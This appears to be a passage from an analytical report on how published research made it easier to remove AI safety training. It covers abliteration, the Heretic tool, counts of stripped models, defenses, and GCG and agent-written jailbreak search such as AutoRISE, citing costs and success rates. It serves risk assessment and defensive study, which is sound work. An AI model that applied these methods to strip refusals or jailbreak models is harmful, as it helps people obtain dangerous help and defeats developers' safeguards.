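Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of their method at under $5 for a model of the same size. By the earlier uplift calculation, that saves up to $195. But fine-tuning was getting cheaper too. Volkov (2024), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, reported in *Badllama 3* on July 1, 2024 that standard fine-tuning could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The smaller Llama 3 8B took half an hour on a free cloud service. Compared with fine-tuning at those prices, abliteration saved no money on computing.

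| | Lermen and colleagues (October 2023) | Arditi and colleagues (June 2024) | Volkov (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | fine-tuning | removing the refusal direction | fine-tuning |
| Cost for a 70B model | under $200, with data | under $5 | under $2.50, without data |
| Harmful answers for training | yes | none | thousands |
| Made public | results and an outline of the method | method and working code | results and method, no training data |

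Volkov also compared fine-tuning with removing the refusal direction on Llama 3 70B, using edited weights that Arditi and colleagues had supplied. On requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the attack success rate was 96 percent after fine-tuning and 100 percent after removing the direction. On harassment requests, it was 100 percent after fine-tuning and 80 percent after removing the direction. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 91.6 to 87.0, while the score after removing the direction was 92.5. Neither method was clearly better for someone able to use both.

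The more important difference is in the data and skill required. Fine-tuning needs examples of harmful answers, and a person who wants to remove a model's refusals may not have another model that will write them. Volkov used two private collections, one of about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and one of about 18,000. Public collections of answers labeled for harmfulness also existed, so a determined person could have assembled a training set with some work. Removing the refusal direction requires only harmful requests, and safety researchers had already published plenty in benchmarks. It also involves no training run to set up or to go wrong.

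### From forum post to tutorial

Arditi and four others on the team published the first account in late April 2024 as a preview of the paper. Their post on an AI safety research forum, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, came with a demonstration notebook of explanations and working code that readers can run in a web browser.

Meta had released Llama 3 earlier that month. Volkov notes that a high-quality stripped copy of the 70-billion-parameter version was public 20 days after the release, less than two weeks after the forum post. That copy was abliterated by a hobbyist known as FailSpy. Until then, most of the public evidence that anyone could cheaply strip a model of this size had been in research papers.

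Maxime Labonne published a tutorial, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, on June 13, 2024. He credits FailSpy's notebook, which FailSpy adapted from the researchers' own. The paper went online a few days later, so the method had a popular name, a hobbyist's software library and a step-by-step guide before most academics could have read about it.

Labonne's version also relied on TransformerLens, a free library for looking inside language models and changing their activations. Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal-direction paper, created the library with Joseph Bloom, and Arditi and colleagues had used it in their exploratory work. The harmful requests in the tutorial came from data that academics had released with a study of jailbreaks. The tutorial therefore combined a research finding, an interpretability library and a set of test prompts, all published for other purposes. TransformerLens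 probably helped little by itself, since a competent programmer can read out activations without it, but it saved hobbyists from writing that part.

Labonne had more trouble with quality than Arditi and colleagues did. The model, merged from several versions of Llama 3 8B, scored lower on every benchmark after abliteration. Labonne repaired most of the damage with nearly seven hours of additional training on six GPUs, though the mathematics score didn't recover. This retraining takes much more work than the edit and, unlike the edit, requires someone who knows how to train a model. People who only wanted the refusals gone could skip the retraining and accept a somewhat worse model.

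In a later comment on the forum post, Nanda counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each. The team had discussed whether to release the method before publication, and Nanda had thought it was clearly fine, because anyone who really wanted a model with its refusals removed could already fine-tune one. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, "there was real demand!" He guessed that people preferred abliteration because it was easier and cheaper, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it.

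### Did it only "marginally" lower the bar?

The paper's ethics statement says that the method "marginally lowers the bar for jailbreaking open-source model weights" but doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing models openly. The forum post makes much the same argument and adds that the developers of all these chat models had also published the base models, the versions from before safety training.

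For people who could already fine-tune a model, "marginally" is fair and may even overstate the help, since they saved only a few hours and the trouble of finding data. For everyone else, removing a model's refusals became much easier. Before April 2024, a newcomer had to learn to train a model and collect harmful answers. Lermen and colleagues had withheld their data, stripped model and exact methods so that others couldn't easily copy them. By mid-June, a newcomer could follow a tutorial. These newcomers are in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Base models didn't serve them well as a substitute, because a model without chat training tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

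The ethics statement compared the new method with what was already known to be possible. A better comparison would have been with what was already packaged for use, and by that standard the researchers' notebook probably mattered more than their mathematics. If the paper had included the formula but not the code, the method would still have reached FailSpy and others, but perhaps more slowly.

Nanda's count supports this reading, but it has the same weakness as Intezer's map of hacking tools. It doesn't show how many of the people who made the 5,000 models could have fine-tuned them instead. Many of the models are probably near-duplicates, and many of their users may only want fiction without lectures. Labonne complained that refusals limit a model's flexibility.

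The other half of the judgment, about overall risk, holds up better. Once someone uploads a stripped model, anyone can download it, and Nanda still believes that such models would have been available either way. Abliteration plausibly changed how soon a stripped copy of a new model appears and how many minor models get one at all. Volkov gives a delay of 20 days for Llama 3 but no figure for earlier models, so the size of that change is unknown.

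Somebody else might also have found the method before long. The forum post says another team had already extracted "harmfulness" directions from the model Vicuna 13B and used them to make it refuse more often. A different group had found a refusal direction that changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions but didn't stop refusals in ordinary conversation. Several researchers were close to the result, and a vector that makes a model refuse more can generally also be used to make it refuse less. If one of them would have found the method six months later, publication in April 2024 gave it to attackers six months early, for use on models that few people considered very dangerous.

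The researchers hoped that proving how fragile refusal training is would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models. Nanda thinks the work probably did raise awareness but doesn't know whether this led anyone to act differently. He thinks the paper's effect on research outweighs all its other effects. It had more than 400 citations when he wrote, and he says it inspired at least some work inside every leading AI company.

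### More than one direction

Part of that research has revised the paper's main claim. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by step-by-step adjustment rather than by subtracting averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. On average, the directions they found did 40 percent less damage to TruthfulQA scores than those found by the original method.

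They also found regions of such directions, called refusal cones. A refusal cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic directions in any positive proportions, and each of these mixtures controls refusal. All the models they tested had cones with up to five basic directions, and larger models seemed able to support more.

This could mean either that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusing or that it has one mechanism that many directions reach. In the two-number example, subtracting along r̂ leaves everything at right angles to r̂ untouched, but a real model has dozens of layers, and a change in one layer affects the next, so directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often weakened another in later layers, even though the two were at right angles. They therefore counted two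 directions as independent only if removing either one left the other equally strong in the activations at every layer they examined. Several refusal directions met this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original single direction, which is evidence for separate mechanisms.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. A model may refuse because a request is criminal, because a question is too vague, or because it has no body and so can't say what it had for lunch. The typical similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

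But adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused almost everything, harmful or not, and only the style of the refusal differed. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Removing directions had less uniform effects. On Gemma 2, removing any single category's direction made the model comply with at most about 14 percent of the harmful requests it had refused, while removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories made it comply with 81 percent. On Llama 3, the best single category reached 39 percent and the mixture almost 70. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into smaller features, they found a core that all kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features for particular topics and styles.

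The shared core would explain why such a crude method works. Averaging over varied harmful requests picks out what the refusals have in common, and removing that is enough to stop most of them. Joad and colleagues studied only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the larger models that interest attackers most may be more complicated. Young describes the evidence that a single direction controls refusal as mixed, and adds that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may not need to remove them all.

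This research gives attackers refusal directions with fewer side effects than the original method's, and a way to combine several when one isn't enough. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help adversaries. They justify publishing it on the grounds that it is valuable for building better safeguards and applies only to models whose weights the attacker has.

### A trillion parameters

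The original 2024 paper warned that its findings might not extend to much larger models. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), of the security company Cracken AI, tested this in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* by trying abliteration on 24 open-weight models. The largest, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the largest model in the original paper.

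Their reason was commercial, as they wanted a model that would help penetration testers but keep its other refusals. So they used only cybersecurity requests in both groups. The harmful requests were for attacks, and the harmless ones covered the same technical topics for teaching or defense. The difference between the two groups' averages should then reflect offensive intent in cybersecurity.

The edit largely worked on Hadetskyi and colleagues' own test set. Kimi K2's refusal rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 100 percent to 7 percent, while the model still refused all requests for explicit content and 75 percent of those about violence. The effect was much weaker on prompts from public benchmarks, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88 percent to 51 percent. The researchers explain that the edited model complies best with requests similar to those they used to find the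 direction. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that misses polite evasions.

The other models varied widely, and size did not predict the outcome. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell by 38.9 points, the larger Qwen3-14B's fell by only 1.4, and Mistral-Large's didn't change. The developer's type of safety training was the best predictor. The resistant models are still vulnerable, because other abliteration tools can strip their refusals if the user doesn't mind losing them on every subject, and most attackers wouldn't mind.

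The price of the edit also matters little for a model as large as Kimi K2. All the experiments on the 24 models took about 600 GPU-hours, or about 75 hours on the team's rented eight-GPU machine. But Kimi K2's files take up more than a terabyte, and anyone running a stripped copy needs expensive hardware, however they obtained it. Hadetskyi and colleagues kept their edited weights private and planned to release their code. Several stripped versions of Kimi K2 that refuse almost nothing were already available, so the private copy would have added very little for an attacker. It would have been more useful to a company that wants a hacking assistant with some limits.

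### Defenses against abliteration

The refusal-direction paper gave defenders a partial explanation of one family of jailbreaks, the strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues examined one such string on the small model Qwen 1.8B. It drew the model's attention away from the harmful part of the request, and the refusal direction then barely appeared in the activations. They tested only one string on one model, so the explanation is preliminary.

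It also gave developers a well-defined attack to train against that takes little compute to run, and Young's review lists several attempts. One team trained Llama-3-8B to refuse even while its refusal direction was suppressed, which cut the attack's success rate from 53 percent to 10 percent. Another team trained models to give longer refusals, which spreads the signal over more of the text. Abliteration then lowered their refusal rate by at most 10 points, compared with 70 to 80 for ordinary models. A third approach is to train the model so that, once attackers remove its refusals, its answers to most dangerous requests are false.

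These results come mostly from the teams that invented the defenses, and small changes to an attack can reverse them. Young cites a test of defenses designed to resist hostile fine-tuning. An attacker who tried 96 variants of abliteration and kept the best still succeeded on 79 to 98 percent of requests, compared with 99 percent when there was no defense.

Outsiders can't easily see whether developers have adopted any of these defenses, but they can test whether newer models are harder to strip of their refusals. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models, using a program that tunes the edit automatically. After the refusal directions were removed, the share of refusals that the newer release kept ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older release's share. The increase was clearly larger than the variation between runs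 only for OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Two and a half years after the forum post, newer open-weight models are therefore not reliably harder to abliterate than the ones they replaced.

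## Heretic: automatic search replaces expertise

Young compared older and newer models using Heretic, a program that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released as free software in 2025. It combines abliteration with Optuna, a general-purpose optimizer. According to Weidmann's project page, anyone who can run a command-line program can use Heretic without knowing how a language model works inside.

### How the search works

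Abliterating a model involves several choices, such as which parts to edit and how strongly. The edit has to be strong enough to stop the model from refusing without making it worse at everything else. Before Heretic, people usually made these choices from experience and by trial and error.

Heretic chooses its settings by automatic search. It proposes a combination, applies the edit, and scores the result on two measures: how many harmful requests from a fixed set the edited model still refuses, and how far its answers to harmless requests have moved from the original model's. The earliest proposals are more or less random. Later, the optimizer separates the combinations that scored well from the rest and proposes new ones mainly in regions where good scores have been common. It uses only settings and scores, with no information about refusal or language, so the same method could tune an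 unrelated system if someone scored the results.

The two goals conflict. Suppose attempt A leaves 10 refusals and barely changes the model, attempt B leaves 3 and changes it more, and attempt C leaves 12 and changes it more than either. C is worse than A on both counts, so nobody would want it. The choice between A and B depends on how much damage the user will accept in exchange for seven fewer refusals.

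Heretic measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. (Strictly, it picks fragments of words, called tokens.) KL divergence compares the probabilities P of the original model with the probabilities Q of the edited one:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all words i of P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

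Imagine that only two words are possible. The original model begins its answer to a harmless question with "Yes" 90 percent of the time and "No" 10 percent of the time, and after the edit the split is 80 to 20. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

If the edit had left the probabilities unchanged, the result would be 0. A 50–50 split would give 0.37, and a reversal to 10–90 would give 1.76.

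Heretic computes the divergence only for the first token of each answer. This lets the program score many attempts quickly, but the measurement can miss damage that appears halfway through a long calculation.

### What Heretic added

Labonne's tutorial and FailSpy's library had already made the edit public. A commentary titled *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* credits Heretic with making it automatic and repeatable.

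Research by Arditi and colleagues made Heretic's search feasible. A model has billions of parameters, and no optimizer could find a useful change by trying out values for all of them. Once the refusal direction is known, only a handful of numbers remain to be chosen. The optimizer chooses them, replacing the judgment of someone who has abliterated models before. Heretic also packages the whole process: it loads the model, supplies test requests, scores the results, and at the end lets the user save the modified model, upload it to Hugging Face or chat with it. A newcomer probably gains most from this packaging, since a better search method is no use to somebody who can't get the software to run.

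Weidmann also made the edit itself more adjustable than in earlier tools, which gives the optimizer more combinations than a person would have the patience to try. So the search may find better edits as well as saving work. The project page supports this with a comparison on Google's Gemma 3 12B:

| Version | Refusals per 100 harmful requests | KL divergence on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
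| Abliterated by Labonne | 3 | 1.04 |
| Abliterated by huihui-ai | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic, run automatically | 3 | 0.16 |

The table covers only one model, chosen by the tool's author. Its last column is the quantity that Heretic minimizes, so Heretic has an advantage there over people who tune by judgment. Still, the table is decent evidence that an unattended run can match two experienced people on refusals. Weidmann concedes that such numbers can't replace human evaluation.

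Estimates of how much skill Heretic replaced depend on how much was needed before it. Schwartz, an expert quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2026), said that removing guardrails used to take a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab, and that now anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. Both claims seem exaggerated. Hobbyists were already removing guardrails with a tutorial by the summer of 2024, and a $400 laptop can handle only small models. The commentary's description of a shift from a "researcher with time" to a "user with a capable workstation" is more accurate.

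Reports of the time required also vary. A Financial Times journalist used Heretic to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Weidmann says the process takes about 45 minutes for the small Llama 3.1 8B on a gaming graphics card. The difference hardly matters for uplift, because the user can do something else while the program runs.

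As in the earlier worked example, experts save only a few hours, and most of the uplift goes to people who can install a program but couldn't have followed Labonne's notebook and fixed whatever went wrong.

### Would restricting the optimizer have helped?

Optuna's developers could hardly have denied Weidmann access without also denying it to everyone who uses Optuna to tune weather models or spam filters. If Optuna had not existed, Weidmann could have used another optimizer or written a simple one. Trying settings without a clever search method can also work, as it did for the attacker who tried 96 variants of abliteration.

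Other abliteration tools manage without a search. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested Heretic against three of them, called DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy, on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. DECCP needed about two minutes per model and Heretic about 45. On three of the models, Young measured what the edit did to general abilities. Scores for academic knowledge and common sense mostly moved by less than a point. The differences were in grade-school mathematics, shown here as percentages of problems solved:

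| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge | KL divergence after Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 0.317 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 0.248 |

Heretic lowered the models' test scores by an average of 7.8 points, compared with 0.1 for DECCP and 0.3 for ErisForge. Most of Heretic's average comes from a single model, Yi-1.5-9B, whose score collapsed. Each figure comes from one run, but that collapse is far larger than the test's margin of error.

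Young did not match the tools on how much refusal they removed, so the table doesn't establish that the simpler ones are better. A tool that changes a model less will preserve more of its mathematical ability but also leave more refusals in place. The eight models edited with Heretic refused between 2 and 54 of every 100 harmful requests. The lowest figure was for Zephyr-7B, whose makers had trained it without particular attention to safety, and the highest was for StableLM-2-12B.

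Heretic did work on more models than the other tools. It processed all 16, while DECCP processed 11, ErisForge 9 and FailSpy 5, although Young never tried some of the missing combinations. FailSpy's tool depends on TransformerLens, which didn't support most of these models. Heretic works on a model's weights without such a library, so its wide coverage comes from ordinary software engineering, not from Optuna.

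Restricting optimizers would therefore have made abliteration a little more laborious. Some stripped models might also have kept more refusals, and some might have been better at mathematics.

### Flaws in the scores

Heretic optimizes only what it measures, and both of its measures are rough. In the mathematics table, DeepSeek-7B has by far the lowest KL divergence but lost four and a half points, while Mistral-7B, with seven times the divergence, lost almost nothing. Young's November 2026 study found the same weakness in larger models, where keeping the divergence under a fixed limit did not bound the loss of ability.

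Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases is unreliable too, because an answer can contain a warning and still fully answer the request. In the 2025 comparison, Young checked 900 answers from abliterated models with both a phrase search and a trained classifier. The phrase search classed 72 percent as non-refusals, and the classifier 96 percent. In the 2026 study, phrase counts were about right on average but off by a mean of 7 percentage points for individual models.

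Automatic search can also fail. With one of Heretic's older methods, the search's top-ranked version of Gemma 4 31B refused more of Young's held-out requests than the unedited model did. An experienced user would notice and start again, but a newcomer, who benefits most from the tool, might upload the result.

### Changes outside refusal

Mathematics tests measure what a model can do. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examines whether abliteration also changes what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything forbidden. Each model predicted weekly whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would go up or down. Over 18 weeks, with five repetitions, this made 5,400 decisions per model. Two of the four models were the official releases of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, and the other two were copies abliterated by huihui-ai. All four received the same analysts' notes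 and prompt.

The official models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove, but the abliterated copies still predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The market's rise over the period doesn't explain the gap, because both versions read the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The abliterated copies were no more skilled at predicting, and none of the four models beat buying the stocks and holding them.

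Fafuła also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 and write a sentence arguing against its own decision. Abliteration lowered Gemma's average confidence by only 0.008 but raised Qwen's by 0.109. In the sentences, it reduced the rate of words expressing uncertainty from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen.

The optimism result is the firmest because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. The vocabulary findings are exploratory because Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only afterward. Another registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed. The experiment used one task, in Polish, and copies from a single publisher whose exact procedure isn't fully public, so the results may not hold for models made with Heretic.

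Some of the problems with such copies are unrelated to the edit. The Gemma copy came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. An ordinary user would probably have blamed the model or not noticed the problem.

These results give a company that wants an assistant without refusals a reason to retest the whole model after the edit. They may also matter a little to attackers. Someone without expertise who asks an edited model for dangerous instructions depends on its warnings about what might not work, so a model that expresses less doubt could be less useful to them.

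### A standard attack for defenders

Heretic lets defenders repeat the same attack on many models, under the same conditions and with little effort. Young's comparison of five pairs of releases needed this consistency, because with hand-made edits a difference between two models might have come from the person doing the editing. Heretic also has optional features for interpretability research, including plots of how a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests separate from layer to layer.

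Some researchers already test their defenses against Heretic. Young cites a defense that plants decoys so that the usual method of computing a refusal direction produces a misleading one. The defense cut the success rate of a Heretic attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7 percent to 18 percent.

That result may not last. The default method in Heretic 2.0, called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, doesn't look for a refusal direction, so a false direction may not affect it. Its developer says that the older methods increasingly fail on the newest models and that this one does not. Young's test partly supports the claim. The new method lost less of its effectiveness than the older methods did between an older and a newer release in the Gemma and OLMo families, but it lost more in Qwen. Each comparison uses one run of the new method per model.

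The new method also relies more on optimization and less on interpretability research. Earlier tools removed the direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation still starts from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but it fits the edit directly to the desired outcome. If this approach keeps improving, attackers will depend less on what interpretability researchers publish about refusal.

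### Counting stripped models

Heretic spread quickly. Its GitHub page collected about 44,000 stars, which users give with one click to bookmark a project. In March 2026, Weidmann wrote that other people had published well over 1,000 models made with it. By late May, Weidmann put the totals at more than 3,500 models and 13 million downloads, according to a client alert from the law firm Akerman. Weidmann has also claimed that two-thirds of the uncensored models on Hugging Face were made with Heretic.

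Counts of stripped models differ because people count different things. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) reports that 8,159 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names on September 23. Nanda had earlier found about 5,000 by searching for the same word. Such a search misses models labelled only "heretic", including Weidmann's own, and models stripped by fine-tuning. It also counts a model more than once if people have uploaded it in several compressed sizes. WYSU cites research by NCITE, a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped by any other means. That fits Nanda's guess that people prefer the easier and cheaper method.

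The average number of downloads per model is also misleading. Weidmann's figures work out to about 3,700, but one abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B, published by huihui-ai, had about 216,000, according to the forum post *what does abliteration actually cost*. If downloads are that uneven, most of the thousands of models have few users, and removing the least popular half would change very little.

None of these numbers measures harm. One person may download a model five times, and an automated system may download it every night. Most people who download a model may never ask it anything dangerous. If they do, the answer may be wrong, or no better than what they could get from a search engine or an unstripped model. The counts also miss models that are never shared, such as one that a criminal group makes by running Heretic on its own computer.

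Tests of what the models will answer give somewhat more direct evidence of whether they help attackers. The Financial Times and the safety group Alice found that a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a poisonous gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card data and produced stories of child sexual abuse. The stories are harmful in themselves, but the danger of the gas response depends largely on whether it was correct and added anything to what is in a library, which can't be determined just by testing whether the model complies.

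*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run malicious services on top of such models. Some of the demand for these models is therefore criminal, though this finding doesn't show how much.

### Why people say they want them

Weidmann calls safety training "censorship", and many users seem to agree. Comments quoted on the project page praise Heretic's models for giving long, well-formatted answers on sensitive topics and for answering questions the original would have rejected, without becoming stupid. Labonne similarly complains about inflexible refusals.

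Young lists research reasons for removing a model's refusals. Psychologists may want to simulate human behavior without a layer of politeness. Security testers need hostile inputs that a normal model won't write, and people auditing a model for bias want to see what it has learned about a group, which it may refuse to discuss. Fiction writers run into refusals over violence and other mature themes. Guézennec, who teaches AI courses, asks Claude and an uncensored model called Dolphin the same question to show the audience what alignment does.

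Vinay-Umrethe advertises that *heretic*, a successor to Heretic, can reduce flattery and "slop", the stock phrases typical of machine-written text, as well as refusals. Developers of ordinary assistants would also like to eliminate flattery and slop.

These reasons are plausible, but most come from people who make or like the tools. Someone planning to use a stripped model for fraud would have no reason to say so in a product review.

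### After the author stopped

In November 2026, Weidmann's repository was archived on GitHub, so people can still read and copy the code but nobody can change it there. Vinay-Umrethe's version was online on December 2. Heretic's license lets anyone modify and republish the program without asking permission, as long as they pass on the same rights. Unlike ARTEX's users, Heretic's users didn't have to look for a copy, and the thousands of models they had already made work without the program.

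## Published algorithms that search for jailbreaks

Abliteration doesn't work against a closed model because the attacker doesn't have the weights. The attacker needs a jailbreak instead, and until 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks automatically.

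GCG adds a string to the end of a harmful request and automatically optimizes it. It scores the string by how likely the model becomes to start its answer by agreeing, since an answer that starts that way usually continues that way. It then tries many small changes to the string and keeps those that improve the score. To find promising changes, it uses gradients, which measure how the score would respond to small changes in the input. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the search has to run on an open-weight model. The finished string often looks like nonsense, but anyone can paste it into any chatbot.

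### What GCG added

Automatic search for such strings existed before GCG. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. They used each method to find one string on 25 harmful requests, then tested that string on 100 new ones. GCG had no advantage on Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight chat model with little safety training, where both strings succeeded 98 percent of the time. It had a large advantage on Llama-2 7B, which Meta had trained much more carefully to refuse. GCG's string succeeded 84 percent of the time on that model, compared with 35 percent for AutoPrompt's.

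However, an attacker with a copy of Llama-2 had a better option than either, which was to remove the refusals altogether by fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues showed three months later that this could be done cheaply, and the resulting model needs no special string. GCG therefore helps attackers mainly against models that somebody else runs. Against a closed model, it helps only if a string found on an open-weight model also works there.

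### The release

Zou and colleagues published their full method, working code, and AdvBench, a benchmark that includes 500 harmful requests. They printed only fragments of the jailbreak strings they had found and cut the detailed dangerous instructions from their examples. Before publication, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected the examples in the paper to stop working. This coordinated disclosure could fix only the examples, because a company can block known strings on its own servers but anyone with the code can search for new ones.

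"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" gives two main reasons for publishing its methods in full. The first is that the techniques were simple and resembled earlier ones, so any dedicated team would have discovered them eventually. The second is that hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so publication would add little harm for now. The paper predicts that the risk will grow as people give AI systems more autonomy.

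The first reason is weaker than it looks. Shortly before GCG was published, a group that included two of its inventors had reported that automatic search did not produce reliable attacks on chat models. Most criminals were unlikely to succeed soon where specialists had failed, so publication probably gave them the method earlier than they would have found it themselves.

The second reason is better, because it compares GCG with what attackers already had. An experiment in the same paper also suggests that manual jailbreaking took little effort. One of the researchers took the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work.

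### Do the strings work on closed models?

To test whether GCG's attack strings also work on closed models, Zou and colleagues generated strings using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, and tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 new harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short string | Any of four strings |
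|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column counts a success if at least one of the strings works, which is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 are generous because the researchers drew eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

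The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and was therefore partly a copy of the model under attack. Zou and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that the lower rates for newer models may therefore not mean that those models are more robust. They also suspect that a filter in Claude's chat interface stopped some requests before they reached the model.

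Later work found much less transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the searches on the same source models and tested the resulting strings on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much adding a string to a request increased the share of harmful answers. The average increase was zero for Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three for safety on preferences between alternative answers, which is more thorough than training on examples of refusals.

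Even strings that Meade and colleagues optimized directly on Llama-2 13B raised its rate by an average of only 4 points. Strings found on the 7B version didn't reliably work on the 13B version, or vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on these two results because OpenAI could have patched the models without announcing it.

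Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used Zou and colleagues' scoring, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Meade and colleagues called this method brittle and used a trained classifier instead. They also used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original requests contained the word "bomb".

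Strings may still transfer between models despite both teams' results, and an attacker can try several and needs only one to work. But a newcomer who copies a string from the internet can't count on it working, and each failed attempt on a hosted model gives the company another chance to notice the account.

For the closed models of 2026, the best indications come from tests of jailbreaks in general, which don't test GCG strings separately. Timm and colleagues' random search failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reports that established collections of jailbreak prompts largely fail on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. An attacker who relies on old published prompts will therefore have little success against the best-defended models.

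### Models that write jailbreaks

Soon after GCG, researchers began using language models to write jailbreaks. In methods such as PAIR and TAP, one model writes a prompt in ordinary language, reads the target's answer and revises the prompt. These methods don't need access to the target's weights or gradients. Later systems kept a library of strategies that had worked. A fixed program written by people controlled the process in all of these systems.

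*AutoRISE*, from Microsoft, uses a coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6) to rewrite the attack program itself. An evaluation harness runs each new version against the target models for five minutes, and the agent keeps it only if the score improves. The agent also reads which attempts failed and why the judges rejected them. The agent started with nine known techniques, such as role-play.

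The agent produced two sets of 200 prompts each. One set's average success rate on models the agent had not attacked during the search was 17 points higher than that of the best established collection. The other set, which the agent developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, gained up to 16 points on well-defended models. The whole project cost $116, or 29 cents a prompt, and took about 15 hours without any rented processors. The comparison somewhat favors the new prompts, because the older collections were public and developers had time to train their models on them.

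Gautam and colleagues also tested how much depended on letting the agent rewrite the program. They ran 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules:

| What the agent could change | Highest success rate | Average in the last 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The first row is roughly what Optuna does for Heretic. In this test, tuning the settings of known techniques soon stopped helping, while an agent that could invent and combine techniques kept improving.

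Under the first scoring rules, taken from an established benchmark, three judge models agreed with human reviewers 71 percent of the time. The judges often counted an answer as harmful help when it merely discussed a dangerous subject, so the agent would have been rewarded for prompts that produced discussion but little harmful help. New rules raised the agreement to 90 percent.

### Agents that improve the algorithms

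*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that improve on GCG. The agents received code for 33 published attacks, the results of each, and a script for scoring new ones. Their task was to keep writing and testing better search algorithms, and they wrote no jailbreak strings themselves.

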